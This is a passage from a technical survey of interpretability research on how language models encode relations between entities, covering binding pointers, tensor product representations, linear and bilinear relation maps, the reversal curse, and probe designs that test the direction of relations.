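With 20 groups of entities, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma 2 2B, and many of the other answers came from nearby groups. The name and the pointer were more precise there. A formula that combined position, name and pointer predicted the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone reached 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every entity the same probability.

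The models need the pointer because they process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the hidden state of "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name labelled "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues also checked that the pointer isn't just the answer. They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which doesn't occur in the first. The model didn't answer "cod" after the replacement, but it did when they replaced the state one layer later, after retrieval.

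Two other studies support parts of this account. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found that position works well at the ends of a list but poorly in the middle. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found separate signals for order and for the name in the queries and keys that determine attention.

A probe for order can therefore be accurate and still miss much of what determines the model's answer. Most of these methods also estimate directions by averaging. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) points out that such estimates may understate a mechanism that is nonlinear or changes between layers.

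### Several links in one vector

Adding a label works when each token has its own hidden state. It fails if one hidden state, such as that of a full stop, has to encode both people's jobs. The sum

f(nurse) + c₁ + f(physicist) + c₂

is the same whichever job has which label. The tensor product representation from the first section avoids this, since it multiplies each item's vector by a role vector instead of adding a label. With the items as fillers f and their places as roles r, the whole structure is

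h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each ⊗ gives a table of products, and the matrix W and the vector b turn the sum of these tables into a hidden state of the right size.

In the example, the jobs can be the fillers, and "Greg's job" and "Laura's job" the roles. Let the fillers be nurse = (2, 1) and physicist = (0, 3), and the roles Greg = (1, 1) and Laura = (1, −1). Leaving out W and b, the two possible texts give these tables:

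| | Greg's part | Laura's part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg is a nurse, Laura a physicist | (2, 2), (1, 1) | (0, 0), (3, −3) | (2, 2), (4, −2) |
| Greg is a physicist, Laura a nurse | (0, 0), (3, 3) | (2, −2), (1, −1) | (2, −2), (4, 2) |

Each pair of brackets is one row of a table. The sums now differ, and we can recover each job. The vector (0.5, 0.5) has a dot product of 1 with Greg's role and 0 with Laura's. Its dot products with the rows of the first sum give (2, 1), the vector for "nurse". With the second sum, they give (0, 3), the vector for "physicist". This operation, called unbinding, is linear. Zhang and McCoy therefore argue that a successful linear probe may also be unbinding, and they construct working probes directly from filler and role vectors.

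### Which roles fit real models

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether hidden states have this form. Its method, DISCOVER, starts with a guess about the roles, then learns the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that bring the formula as close as possible to the model's hidden states. Finally, it replaces the real hidden states with the formula's output. If whatever reads this output still gives the right result, the formula has captured the information needed to produce it.

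The first experiment on language models used the hidden state of the full stop in seven models with up to 27 billion parameters. A separate network learned to reconstruct the whole sentence from this one vector. The researchers compared three kinds of role, shown here for "spy" in "The spy helped the poet":

| Kind of role | Role of "spy" |
|---|---|
| None (bag of words) | present |
| Sequential | second from the left, fourth from the right |
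| Syntactic | subject of the main verb |

A formula with the roles of subject, verb and object worked perfectly for simple sentences. But the subject was always the second word, so this result doesn't show whether the model uses syntax or word order. In more varied sentences, including passives and sentences with two clauses, sequential roles did much better than syntactic ones. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the network reconstructed 71% of sentences from the real hidden states and 96% from the formula with sequential roles. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model encodes the structure with some noise, which the formula removes.

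The second experiment replaced GPT-OSS's hidden states for the varying parts of the input, at every layer, while the model performed six tasks. The tasks included arithmetic, running computer code and turning active sentences into passives. Here the best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective of the object" for the language tasks. Each token's hidden state also had to include the earlier tokens. With these roles, accuracy on every task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's original accuracy. Sequential roles did reasonably well, but not as well as the task-specific ones.

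#### Why the best roles differ

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the full stop mainly encodes the order of the words. Their experiments with small networks suggest that the result differs elsewhere because the roles that fit best depend on what the task needs. Roles counted from the left generally fit better when a network had learned to copy a list of letters, and roles counted from the right fit better when it had learned to reverse the list. A bag of words was enough when the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, because their original order no longer mattered.

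At the full stop, the score depended on reproducing the sentence word for word. This requires each word's position in the sentence, which sequential roles give and a dependency tree doesn't directly show. To make a sentence passive, by contrast, the model has to find the subject and the object, however many words come before them. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the two experiments also differed in which tokens they covered and how they defined roles and measured success.

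Interventions support the claim that GPT-OSS relies on sentence structure in these tasks. The researchers subtracted the part of the formula for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the part for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. The model then usually responded as if "polite" described the subject. Such edits succeeded 98% of the time for adjectives and 90.3% of the time on average over 31 kinds of intervention on all six tasks. Edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed.

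The formula also worked for many combinations of filler and role that were not in its training data. A separate stored vector for each combination could not explain this, so the fillers and roles must combine in a regular way. But a good fit does not identify the exact roles a model uses. For instance, roles that count positions from both ends would perfectly fit a model that counts only from the left. The language tasks also do not separate subjects from agents, because their input sentences were active and the subject was normally the one who acted.

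## Relations as maps from one entity to another

To complete "Paris is the capital of" with a fact it learned in training, a model must turn the hidden state of "Paris" into one that makes "France" the most likely next word. Researchers have tested whether the same simple operation does this for every capital and its country. If it does, its form determines how to recover Paris from France.

### Translations, linear maps and bilinear scores

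Let s be the vector of the subject and o the vector of the object. The simplest operation is a translation, which adds the same vector v to every subject:

o = s + v

For example, let Paris be (1, 1), France (3, 2), Rome (1, 4) and Italy (3, 5). Adding v = (2, 1) to either capital gives its country, and adding −v to either country gives its capital.

A translation, which adds the same vector v to every entity's vector, can't represent "is a city in". If Paris + v and Lyon + v both equal France, then Paris and Lyon have the same vector. It can't represent a symmetric relation such as "is married to" either. If Ann and Ben are married, then Ann + v = Ben and Ben + v = Ann. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Ann + 2v = Ann, so v is zero and Ann and Ben have the same vector. The only symmetric relation a translation can represent is the one in which each entity is related only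 to itself.

A linear map multiplies the subject by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b:

o = Ws + b

Solving for s gives the reverse, s = W⁻¹(o − b), but the inverse W⁻¹ exists only if W never sends two different vectors to the same result. Take these vectors:

| Paris | Lyon | Rome | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

Let b be zero, and let W move the first number of a vector into second place and put a 0 in front. This turns both Paris and Lyon into (0, 1), which is France, and Rome into (0, −1), which is Italy. The map is correct for all three cities, but it discards the number that distinguishes Paris from Lyon, so it has no inverse. The usual substitute is the pseudo-inverse W†, which undoes W as far as possible. Here it turns France into (1, 0), the point halfway between Paris and Lyon. That vector contains what the French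 cities have in common, but it is not the vector of any city.

Linear maps can represent some symmetric relations. For instance, a map that flips the sign of the first number turns (2, 1) into (−2, 1) and (−2, 1) back into (2, 1).

A bilinear form works differently, because it doesn't produce an object. It takes a subject and a candidate object and gives the pair a score:

score(s, o) = sᵀMo

To compute the score, multiply every number in s by every number in o, weight each product by the matching entry of the matrix M, and add everything up. If M has a 1 in its first row and second column and zeros elsewhere, the score is the first number of s times the second number of o. With the vectors above, "is a city in" gets these scores:

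| Subject | Object | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | France | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Lyon | France | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Rome | France | −1 × 1 = −1 |
| France | Paris | 0 × 0.5 = 0 |

The reverse relation, "contains the city", needs only the transpose Mᵀ, which is M with its rows and columns exchanged. For any vectors,

oᵀMᵀs = sᵀMo

so France paired with Paris or Lyon now scores 1, and France paired with Rome scores −1. The transpose always exists, however many cities share a country. If M equals its own transpose, the order of the two entities makes no difference and the relation is symmetric.

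The bilinear score equals (Mᵀs) · o, so it applies a linear map to the subject and compares the result with each candidate. A linear map used on its own has to produce a vector close to the object's, while a bilinear score only has to be higher for the right candidate than for the others.

### Linear maps taken from the model

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for linear maps in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They called these maps linear relational embeddings. In "Miles Davis plays the", s is the hidden state of the last token of "Miles Davis" at an earlier layer, and o is the last-layer state from which the model predicts "trumpet". Let F be everything the model computes between the two. For subjects close to some example s₀,

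F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀)

where J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each number in the output reacts to a small change in each number of the input. Hernandez and colleagues averaged J over eight examples to get W, and averaged the expression in brackets to get b. The resulting map reacted too weakly to changes of subject, so they also multiplied W by a constant greater than 1.

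They took the map from the model's own computation and did not train it on labels, so it can't memorise answers as a trained probe can. They measured its faithfulness, which is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same first token. Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the 47 relations. Translations did worse. Linear maps applied to the subject's static vector also did worse, so the word's identity alone doesn't explain the success. No method got above 6% for the relation between a company and its chief executive, although GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies.

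Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the maps to change the model's answers. To replace the answer o with o′, they added W†(o′ − o) to the subject's hidden state. These edits tended to work better for relations whose maps were more faithful (correlation 0.84).

The maps could recover facts that the model did not give in its answer. In one test, each prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the capital. GPT-J gave the true answer for 2% of nearly 12,000 such prompts, while the map, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave it for 54%.

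### What the matrix contributes

A faithful map for "is the capital of" may encode a broader property than that relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of all the others. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several reached more than 70% on another one. For example, the maps for the gender stereotypically associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait overlapped. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties such as "country of X". Such a map would lead from Paris to France for both "is a city in" and "is the capital of".

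Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, separated the two parts of the map in OLMo 3 7B, an open model. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia, and combined the constant b for "capital" with different matrices:

| Matrix combined with the constant for "capital" | Correct capitals out of 22 |
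|---|---|
| From "capital" | 12 |
| From "largest city" | 12 |
| From the prompt "[country] is known for" | 7 |
| None | 0 |

With the constant b for "capital", the matrix W for "largest city" gave as many correct capitals as the matrix for "capital". So b mostly determines the relation, and W mostly passes on what the hidden state contains about the country. The constant for "largest city" gave 12 correct answers with its own matrix and 8 with the matrix for "capital", so the matrices are not fully interchangeable, but an inverse of W would still not reverse one particular relation.

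How much W and b each contribute may depend on the kind of relation. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that for relations between forms of a word, W alone did nearly as well as W and b together.

Rohweder and colleagues also explain why a linear map works much better for some relations than for others. In OLMo, faithfulness was 88% for capitals but 7% for people's fathers and 5% for chief executives. They computed Jacobians with the neutral prompt "[entity] is known for" and checked how highly the resulting readout ranked the model's answer to each relation's question. Across 28 relations, these ranks correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, although the readout used no information about the relation. A linear map therefore seems to work when the answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state.

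Frequency could also explain part of the result, since the number of training documents that mention the object had a correlation of 0.57 with faithfulness. When there are few possible answers, as with continents, a map can do well with little information about the subject. Scoring only the first token also inflates some results. When asked where people had studied, OLMo began 54 of 91 answers with "University", and a map can match that token without encoding which university it was.

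The Jacobian is only an approximation. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* tests for linear relations without it and finds that the result varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation.

### From objects back to subjects

The pseudo-inverse can't return a particular French city, but a probe can use what French cities have in common. In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2024) computed W†(o − b) for each object, averaged it over examples, scaled it to length 1 and called the result a linear relational concept. One such vector represents "located in France" and another "located in China". The probe assigns a city to the country whose vector has the largest dot product with the city's hidden state.

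In Llama 2 7B, this probe was right 81% of the time, compared with 73% for an ordinary linear classifier and 70% for averages of the subjects' hidden states. The vectors could also change the model's answers. For example, subtracting "located in France" from the hidden state of "Paris" and adding "located in Germany" is meant to make the model favour Germany. Such edits succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary classifier. In GPT-J, only the advantage in changing answers was statistically significant.

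Chanin and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse of rank 192, which keeps 192 of 4,096 directions. They had to leave out capitals and other one-to-one relations because each object needs at least one subject for training and another for testing. Their method runs the map backwards, but they did not test whether a model can get from a country to its capital.

#### Hierarchies

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, extended the method to chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. They estimated a separate map for each step, with one matrix from cities to countries and another from countries to regions. To test generalisation, they split each hierarchy near the top. In the geographical one, they estimated the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The maps can be tested on new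 parents because the vector for a parent such as Japan comes from Japan's own hidden state. The ordinary classifier can't predict a parent that is missing from its training data, so they added some of the test data to its training set.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, are averages over the levels of each hierarchy:

| Hierarchy | Ordinary classifier | Probe from linear maps | Successful edits with the maps |
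|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 55 | 68 | 67 |
| Research topics | 36 | 52 | 35 |
| People by occupation | 63 | 89 | 65 |
| Organisations | 72 | 93 | 57 |
| Organisms | 55 | 72 | 57 |

Accuracy and the success rate of edits were highest when the pseudo-inverse kept about 150 to 250 dimensions. A map from one hierarchy often still identified parents in another, but edits across hierarchies mostly failed. The accuracy may therefore depend partly on something less specific than the relation, such as a general similarity between the hidden states of a thing and its category. Results also differed among the four models. In Qwen3 14B, the largest, accuracy was between 76% and 90% on all hierarchies except research topics, but only 12% of edits succeeded on the organism hierarchy.

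The predicted chains are sometimes inconsistent. The probe placed the Chinese city of Leping in India at one step, but at the other steps it correctly placed China in Eastern Asia and Eastern Asia in Asia. The tests also only go from child to parent, so a probe that chooses among possible parents of Osaka never has to reject the claim that Japan is part of Osaka.

### Recognising which relation holds

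Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, turned the task around and trained probes to identify the relation. They gave the model a sentence with two entities blanked out, let it fill in the first one, and read its internal states just before it produced the second. The probe had five training examples for each of five relations, so guessing would give 20%. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

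| Input to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full state at the attention layers | 86.8% |
| Contribution of each attention head, taken separately | 91.1% |
| Only what each head takes from the first entity | 64.6% |

Most of the usable information comes from words other than the first entity. This makes sense because the blanked sentence usually states the relation, as in "She is the wife of Bollywood actor …". The probe may therefore detect a relation stated in the input as much as one the model learned in training.

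The probe distinguished between 16 relations with an average F1 of 72%, ranging from 40% for "part of" to 99% for the constellation that a star belongs to. It was less precise for relations with many possible objects and for those whose entity pairs also tend to be linked in other ways.

The probe was more precise when the example sentences for a relation resembled one another, so Popovič and Färber checked whether it relied on words typical of the relation. They compared each word's contribution to a prediction with how typical the word was of the predicted relation. The correlation was only about 0.1, and the two were strongly aligned in 5% to 8% of errors. They conclude that typical words are not the main basis of the probe's decisions. But nearly half of the positive evidence fell on such words, and the error figure excludes cases where they led to the right answer.

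The study doesn't test direction, because Popovič and Färber made the model produce the object every time. They changed the prompts for sentences that mentioned the object first, where the model would otherwise have had to recall the subject and the inverse relation would have applied.

### The reversal curse

A model trained on "A is B" may fail to answer questions that go from B to A, which is called the reversal curse. For example, a model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" may be unable to say who directed "A Journey Through Time". The usual explanation is that next-word prediction trains the model to produce B after A, but not A after B.

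Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared three ways of training:

- Next-word prediction, as in most current models.
- Masked-word prediction, as in BERT, where the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides.
- Next-word prediction with a masked copy. The model first sees the fact with some words hidden and then has to write it out in full from left to right.

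For most facts, the training data included both directions, so the models could learn that the relations are reversible. For the test facts it included only the forward direction. The scores are the percentages of reverse questions that the models answered correctly:

| Test facts | Next word | Masked words | Next word with masked copy | Masking, but never of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between artificial symbols | near 0 | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
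| Comparisons of nonsense words | near 0 | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | near 0 | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Both kinds of masking help. The table doesn't show which kind is better on the last two sets, because the masked-word model there was BERT-large and the other two methods used versions of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters.

The last column explains much of the success. When Coda-Forno and colleagues hid only the relation or B, never A, the models answered no reverse questions correctly. An example with A hidden requires the model to produce A from B, so the models succeeded only if training had included the reverse task in some form. With masked-word prediction, including the reverse task wasn't enough. On the artificial symbols, only a version that masked both A and B worked reliably.

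He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, found that training in both directions may leave much of the problem in place. They studied LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. They continued its training on statements of the form "A's parent is B", then trained it to answer questions with the same wording:

| Question | Direction | Correct |
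|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | forward | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | forward | 24.5% |
| Whose parent is B? | reverse | 24.9% |
| Who is B's child? | reverse | 46.7% |

The second question has the same answer as the first, but the model did as badly on it as on the harder of the two reverse questions. A low score on a reverse question can therefore come from unfamiliar wording as well as the change of direction. As a remedy, He and colleagues proposed masking whole names instead of parts of them and adding some reversed facts to the training data. This raised the three low scores by only 1 to 4 points.

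### Bilinear structure in synthetic families

In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that next-word prediction alone can be enough, and used probes to investigate why. They invented 1,000 families of ten people. Each family includes three married couples, and each couple has a son and a daughter. Each family is described by 36 facts, which use eight relations (husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister). The facts are short strings such as "Jacob Scott Wall son Dalton Scott Wall", meaning that Jacob's son is Dalton.

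The training data contained all 36 facts for 500 families. For the other 500, it left out who everyone's father and mother are, and models were tested on whether they could infer these facts. To infer that Dalton's father is Jacob, a model has to reverse the fact that Jacob's son is Dalton. It also has to distinguish Jacob from his wife Jamie, since Dalton is her son too.

Kim and colleagues trained 27 transformers with 206 million parameters each, varying the random seed and the weight decay. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but every model with weight decay below 1 failed the test. At higher values, some models still failed and others answered almost every question correctly. The probing experiments compared models with less than 40% accuracy, which the team called reversal cursed,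 with models above 98%. Each family has three fathers and three mothers, so a model that identified only the family could reach 33% accuracy by choosing at random among the three fathers or the three mothers.

This success seems to conflict with the near-zero scores that Coda-Forno and colleagues found for next-word prediction. The format of the data may partly explain the difference. Kim and colleagues put all the facts about a family into one document and shuffled their order 1,000 times. Jacob's name therefore often came right after sentences about Dalton, so the models were trained to predict the parent's name when the child's name appeared earlier in the text. Neither team tested this explanation.

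#### Three probes, layer by layer

The probes read the hidden states at the last token of each person's name. Kim and colleagues fitted them on 125 families and tested them on 125 others, all from the half with complete training data. The translation is the average difference between the object's and subject's hidden states. The linear map is a linear relational embedding based on ten examples per relation. For the bilinear probe, they chose the matrix M so that sᵀMo is close to 1 for true pairs and 0 for all others, with a penalty on large weights.

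The baseline is again one in three, because a probe that used the family and the relation but not the subject would, for a question about someone's husband, choose among the family's three husbands.

| Probe | Models with the reversal curse | Models without it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | low at all layers | near or below one third on average; high only for husband and wife |
| Linear map | low on average; high for a few relations in some models | near or below one third |
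| Bilinear | low at all layers | rises sharply in layers 6 to 9 of 12, with a peak above 95% |

Kim and colleagues call husband and wife a symmetric pair, but "husband" and "wife" are separate relations in this data, each the reverse of the other. Adding a vector v can therefore map wives to husbands, and subtracting it can map husbands to wives. This is consistent with the proof that translations can't represent symmetric relations. A translation can't be exact for "father", because a brother and sister have different vectors but the same father.

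The models with the reversal curse had learned the facts about the probed families perfectly, but none of the probes could read those facts reliably. These models must store the facts in a form other than those the probes test for.

The contrast between the bilinear and linear probes is harder to interpret. A bilinear score is a linear map followed by a comparison, so its success can't mean that linear maps are useless here. The bilinear probe also has about 800,000 trained weights per relation and compares hidden states from the same layer, whereas the linear map is not trained on the answers and has to predict the state from which the model produces its next word. Kim and colleagues showed that using 500 examples instead of ten did not improve the linear map. A linear map trained on the same pairs as M would be a fairer comparison.

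#### Transposes and products

The team then tested whether the matrices could be combined like the relations they represent. In models without the curse, the transpose of the matrix for "husband" identified wives with high accuracy in the same middle layers. This adds little to the earlier result, because the transpose gives each pair the same score as the original matrix. The only change is that the probe now selects the highest-scoring wife for each man instead of the highest-scoring husband for each woman.

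Multiplying the matrices is a harder test. In these families a mother's husband is the father, so the product of the matrices for "mother" and "husband" should work as a matrix for "father". The fitting procedure doesn't guarantee this, but accuracy was again high in the middle layers. In models with the curse, accuracy was low at every layer.

#### Editing one fact

If a model stores connected facts together, changing one should affect the others. Kim and colleagues briefly trained part of a single layer in each model on the fact that a woman had a new husband. They then asked the model who the new husband's wife was, who her children's father was and who the new husband's children were. They made 50 such edits per model at each of the 12 layers.

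Both groups of models learned the new fact almost every time. The models without the curse usually also changed the connected facts, while those with the curse almost never did and lost more unrelated facts. Across models, the best accuracy of the bilinear probe predicted how well edits spread, with an R² of 0.94. But most models either failed or succeeded almost completely, so the difference between the two groups could account for most of that correlation. Edits worked best in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the bilinear probe was most accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to take effect while the structure is still forming.

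All of these models learned only family relations. Kim and colleagues leave open whether large language models trained on ordinary text contain similar structures.

### Whether the two directions share one stored fact

A model that answers in both directions might store one fact and read it either way, or it might store a separate fact for each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined this in the models that had overcome the reversal curse through masking. They recorded the feed-forward activations at the point where the model predicts the missing name, for the forward and reverse questions, and measured the cosine distance between the two.

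The two directions were far apart at all layers. In the model trained with masked copies, a fact was closer to other facts about the same A than to its own reverse. In the masked-word model, a fact was about as far from its reverse as from an unrelated fact.

We would expect large distances even if the model stored only one fact, because at that point it is about to produce B in one case and A in the other, and its internal states have to differ for that reason alone. In the example with cities, the same matrix M is used in both directions, yet one question leads to the vector for France and the other to vectors for French cities.

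Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore also looked for a consistent vector difference between each fact and its reverse. They subtracted the reverse's vector from the fact's, and trained a linear probe to distinguish these differences from those between two separate facts. For the model trained with masked copies, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For the masked-word model, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same A. The team concludes that both models behave as if they store each direction separately, but notes that this test would miss a nonlinear link between the two.

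Some linear links would escape it too. The probe looks for a direction that the differences have in common, so it is suited to finding translations. Suppose that a quarter turn leads from every fact to its reverse:

| | First fact | Second fact |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Reverse | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Forward minus reverse | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Forward minus the other forward fact | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |

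A single matrix maps every forward vector to its reverse. But in each of the third and last rows, the two differences point in opposite directions, and no linear probe can separate the two rows. The result therefore rules out a simple translation between the forward and reverse directions, but not a linear map or a shared bilinear form.

Editing is a more direct test. In Kim and colleagues' successful models, editing in a new fact about a woman's husband usually also changed the answer about that man's wife, as one would expect if the two directions share something. Making the same edit in the models trained with masking would show whether their two directions can change independently.

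## Telling a correct statement from its reverse

A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true from the hidden state of the whole statement, usually taken at the full stop. One way to test whether that state encodes the direction of a relation is to pair "Paris is the capital of France" with "France is the capital of Paris". Summed static word vectors would fail this test because the two sums are equal. However, a probe could score 100% on hundreds of such pairs without any information about which city is the capital of which country.

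### How a probe can pass without the fact

A probe can use the type of the first entity or the frequency of a phrase instead of the fact being tested. The table compares three simple rules. One accepts a statement if a city comes first, another if the phrase around "capital" is common in text, and the third if the two entities often occur together.

| Statement | Correct answer | City first | Common phrase | Common pair |
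|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true | true | true | true |
| France is the capital of Paris | false | false | false | true |
| Paris is the capital of Spain | false | true | true | false |
| France has Paris as its capital | true | false | true | true |
| Paris has France as its capital | false | true | false | true |

The original test consists of the first two rows, where "city first" and "common phrase" both score perfectly. "City first" fails on the inverse wording in the last two rows, but "common phrase" does not.

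The false statement about Spain replaces the object with a different country instead of reversing the entities. "Common pair" rejects statements with a replaced object but accepts every reversed statement, and "city first" does the opposite. A probe may therefore do well on replaced objects without any information about direction, or on reversed statements without any information about the facts.

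### A crossed design

Entity types can't give the answer away if both entities are people. Queen Victoria was the mother of Edward VII, so these four statements cross the order of the names with the wording:

| | Victoria comes first | Edward VII comes first |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent** | Victoria is the parent of Edward VII (true) | Edward VII is the parent of Victoria (false) |
| **Child** | Victoria is the child of Edward VII (false) | Edward VII is the child of Victoria (true) |

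A rule that uses only the order of the names, or only the wording, gets exactly two of the four right. The earlier test with swapped agents and patients has the same layout.

The relation must also be asymmetric. *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* (2023) gives the definition

(A, r, B) ⇒ ¬(B, r, A)

which means that if the relation r holds from A to B, it doesn't hold from B to A. "Loves" is directional but not asymmetric. If Ann loves Ben, Ben may love Ann too, so the reversed statement has no certain label. *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (2023) uses 17 relations that meet this requirement, and also warns that an entity's type can reveal the answer.

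Using only people still leaves a shortcut. Parents are older than their children, so a probe could reject "Edward VII is the parent of Victoria" from birth dates alone. It would then also accept "Victoria is the parent of George V", although he was her grandson. A full design needs several steps:

| Step | Example | Shortcut it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the entities | Edward VII is the parent of Victoria | Which words occur, and whether the two entities belong together |
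| Add the inverse wording in both orders | Edward VII is the child of Victoria | Which entity comes first |
| Use entities of one type | People, or numbers with "larger than" | The type of the first entity, even in combination with the wording |
| Swap in other objects | Victoria is the parent of George V | A ranking of the entities, such as by age |
| Hold out whole relations | Train on "parent" and "child", test on "north of" and "south of" | Rules that work for only one relation |

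Researchers have to hold out a relation and its inverse together, since a probe trained on "child" could otherwise use what it learned to classify "parent". None of these steps fully removes phrase frequency as a cue. To measure what remains, researchers can train a classifier on the text alone and compare its score with the probe's.

*Do Models Learn the Directionality of Relations?* (2021) avoids unfamiliar sentences in another way. It tests classifiers that name the relation between two marked entities. Swapping the labels "first entity" and "second entity" changes the correct answer from "father and child" to "child and father". The sentence itself stays the same, so its frequency can't help the classifier.

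### Direction in word analogies

Rezaee and Camacho-Collados (2022), in *Probing Relational Knowledge in Language Models via Word Analogies*, tested direction with sentences of the form "What Paris is to France, Rome is to Italy". They joined the hidden states of the words in question and trained a small neural network to tell correct analogies from wrong ones. They made the wrong analogies in three ways, and compared RoBERTa with fastText's static vectors. The table gives average accuracy over 40 relations, in per cent:

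| Second pair in the wrong analogies | RoBERTa-large | Static vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, such as Italy and Rome | 96.1 | 97.1 |
| Wrong match, such as Rome and France | 78.6 | 69.3 |
| Two words of one type, such as Rome and Tokyo | 91.5 | 90.3 |

The static vectors do slightly better than RoBERTa on reversed pairs, so a model can score well on these pairs without using context, by recognising which word is a country and which is a capital. For this relation, RoBERTa scored 99.2% on reversed pairs but only 77.9% on wrong matches.

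The results for symmetric relations show another shortcut. Exact synonyms have no correct order, so a probe for direction should score about 50% on them, but it scored 70.1%. On gradable antonyms, such as "hot" and "cold", it scored 90.0%. The probe must have learned some regularity in the order in which the dataset lists the words.

Rezaee and Camacho-Collados found that RoBERTa consistently did better on reversed pairs than on pairs of one type, even for relations such as part and whole, where the two words are of similar types. They suggest that word types may therefore not fully explain the direction scores. But a reversed pair has both words in the wrong place, while a pair of one type has only one, so a probe that relied on word types alone would also do better on reversed pairs.

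They also ran a version without a trained probe, which picks whichever of two analogies RoBERTa assigns the higher probability. RoBERTa and the static vectors were again about equal on reversed pairs (88.0% and 88.3%), but RoBERTa was far better on wrong matches (86.5% against 65.7%). So the language model adds information about which words belong together, but not noticeably about direction.

### More general and more specific words

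Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, studied relations between word meanings. "Animal" is a hypernym, or more general term, of "dog", and "beagle" is a hyponym, or more specific one. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a lexical database, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into neutral sentences such as "The word dog relates to animal" and averaged the hidden states of all the tokens. They then trained a linear probe to classify the pairs by relation, with "unrelated" as a fifth class. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs, so the probe couldn't just memorize that "animal" is usually the general term.

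These are the accuracies at the best layer, in per cent, where guessing would give 20:

| Relation | Pythia 70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms (happy, sad) | 68 | 73 | 98 |
| Hyponyms (dog, beagle) | 58 | 64 | 84 |
| Hypernyms (dog, animal) | 54 | 56 | 75 |
| Synonyms (happy, joyful) | 49 | 54 | 74 |
| Unrelated (dog, table) | 55 | 68 | 93 |

The unrelated pairs that Diera and Scherp call controls are not controls in the sense of having arbitrary labels. To recognise an unrelated pair, a probe needs information about which words belong together, and larger models apparently provide more of it. Accuracy on these pairs also rises with model size, and in Llama it is higher than for three of the four relations. Part of the improvement on the other classes could come from the same information, and that part would not require the probe to detect a relation's direction.

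#### Reversing the pairs

For a direct test of direction, Diera and Scherp used only hypernyms, hyponyms and unrelated pairs. They reversed the order of the test words and exchanged the labels, so that a hypernym pair became a hyponym pair and vice versa. The table shows accuracy before and after, in per cent:

| Original relation | Pythia 70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernyms | 69, then 60 | 71, then 63 | 88, then 81 |
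| Hyponyms | 67, then 43 | 74, then 45 | 89, then 65 |
| Unrelated | 67, then 64 | 75, then 71 | 91, then 91 |

A probe that ignored word order would give a pair the same label in both orders and could be right only once, so its two scores could add up to at most 100. The sums for hypernyms and hyponyms are all higher. In Llama, they are 169 for hypernyms and 154 for hyponyms. The probes therefore use word order, although only slightly for hyponyms in the smallest model.

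Diera and Scherp attribute the larger drop for hyponyms to a bias in how models encode the two relations, but the word lists could also have caused it. Reversing the hyponym pair "dog, beagle" gives "beagle, dog", which is an ordinary hypernym pair. If the two lists contained similar words, Llama's 65% on reversed hyponyms should be close to its 88% on original hypernyms. The difference suggests that the probe had partly learned what kinds of words each list contains.

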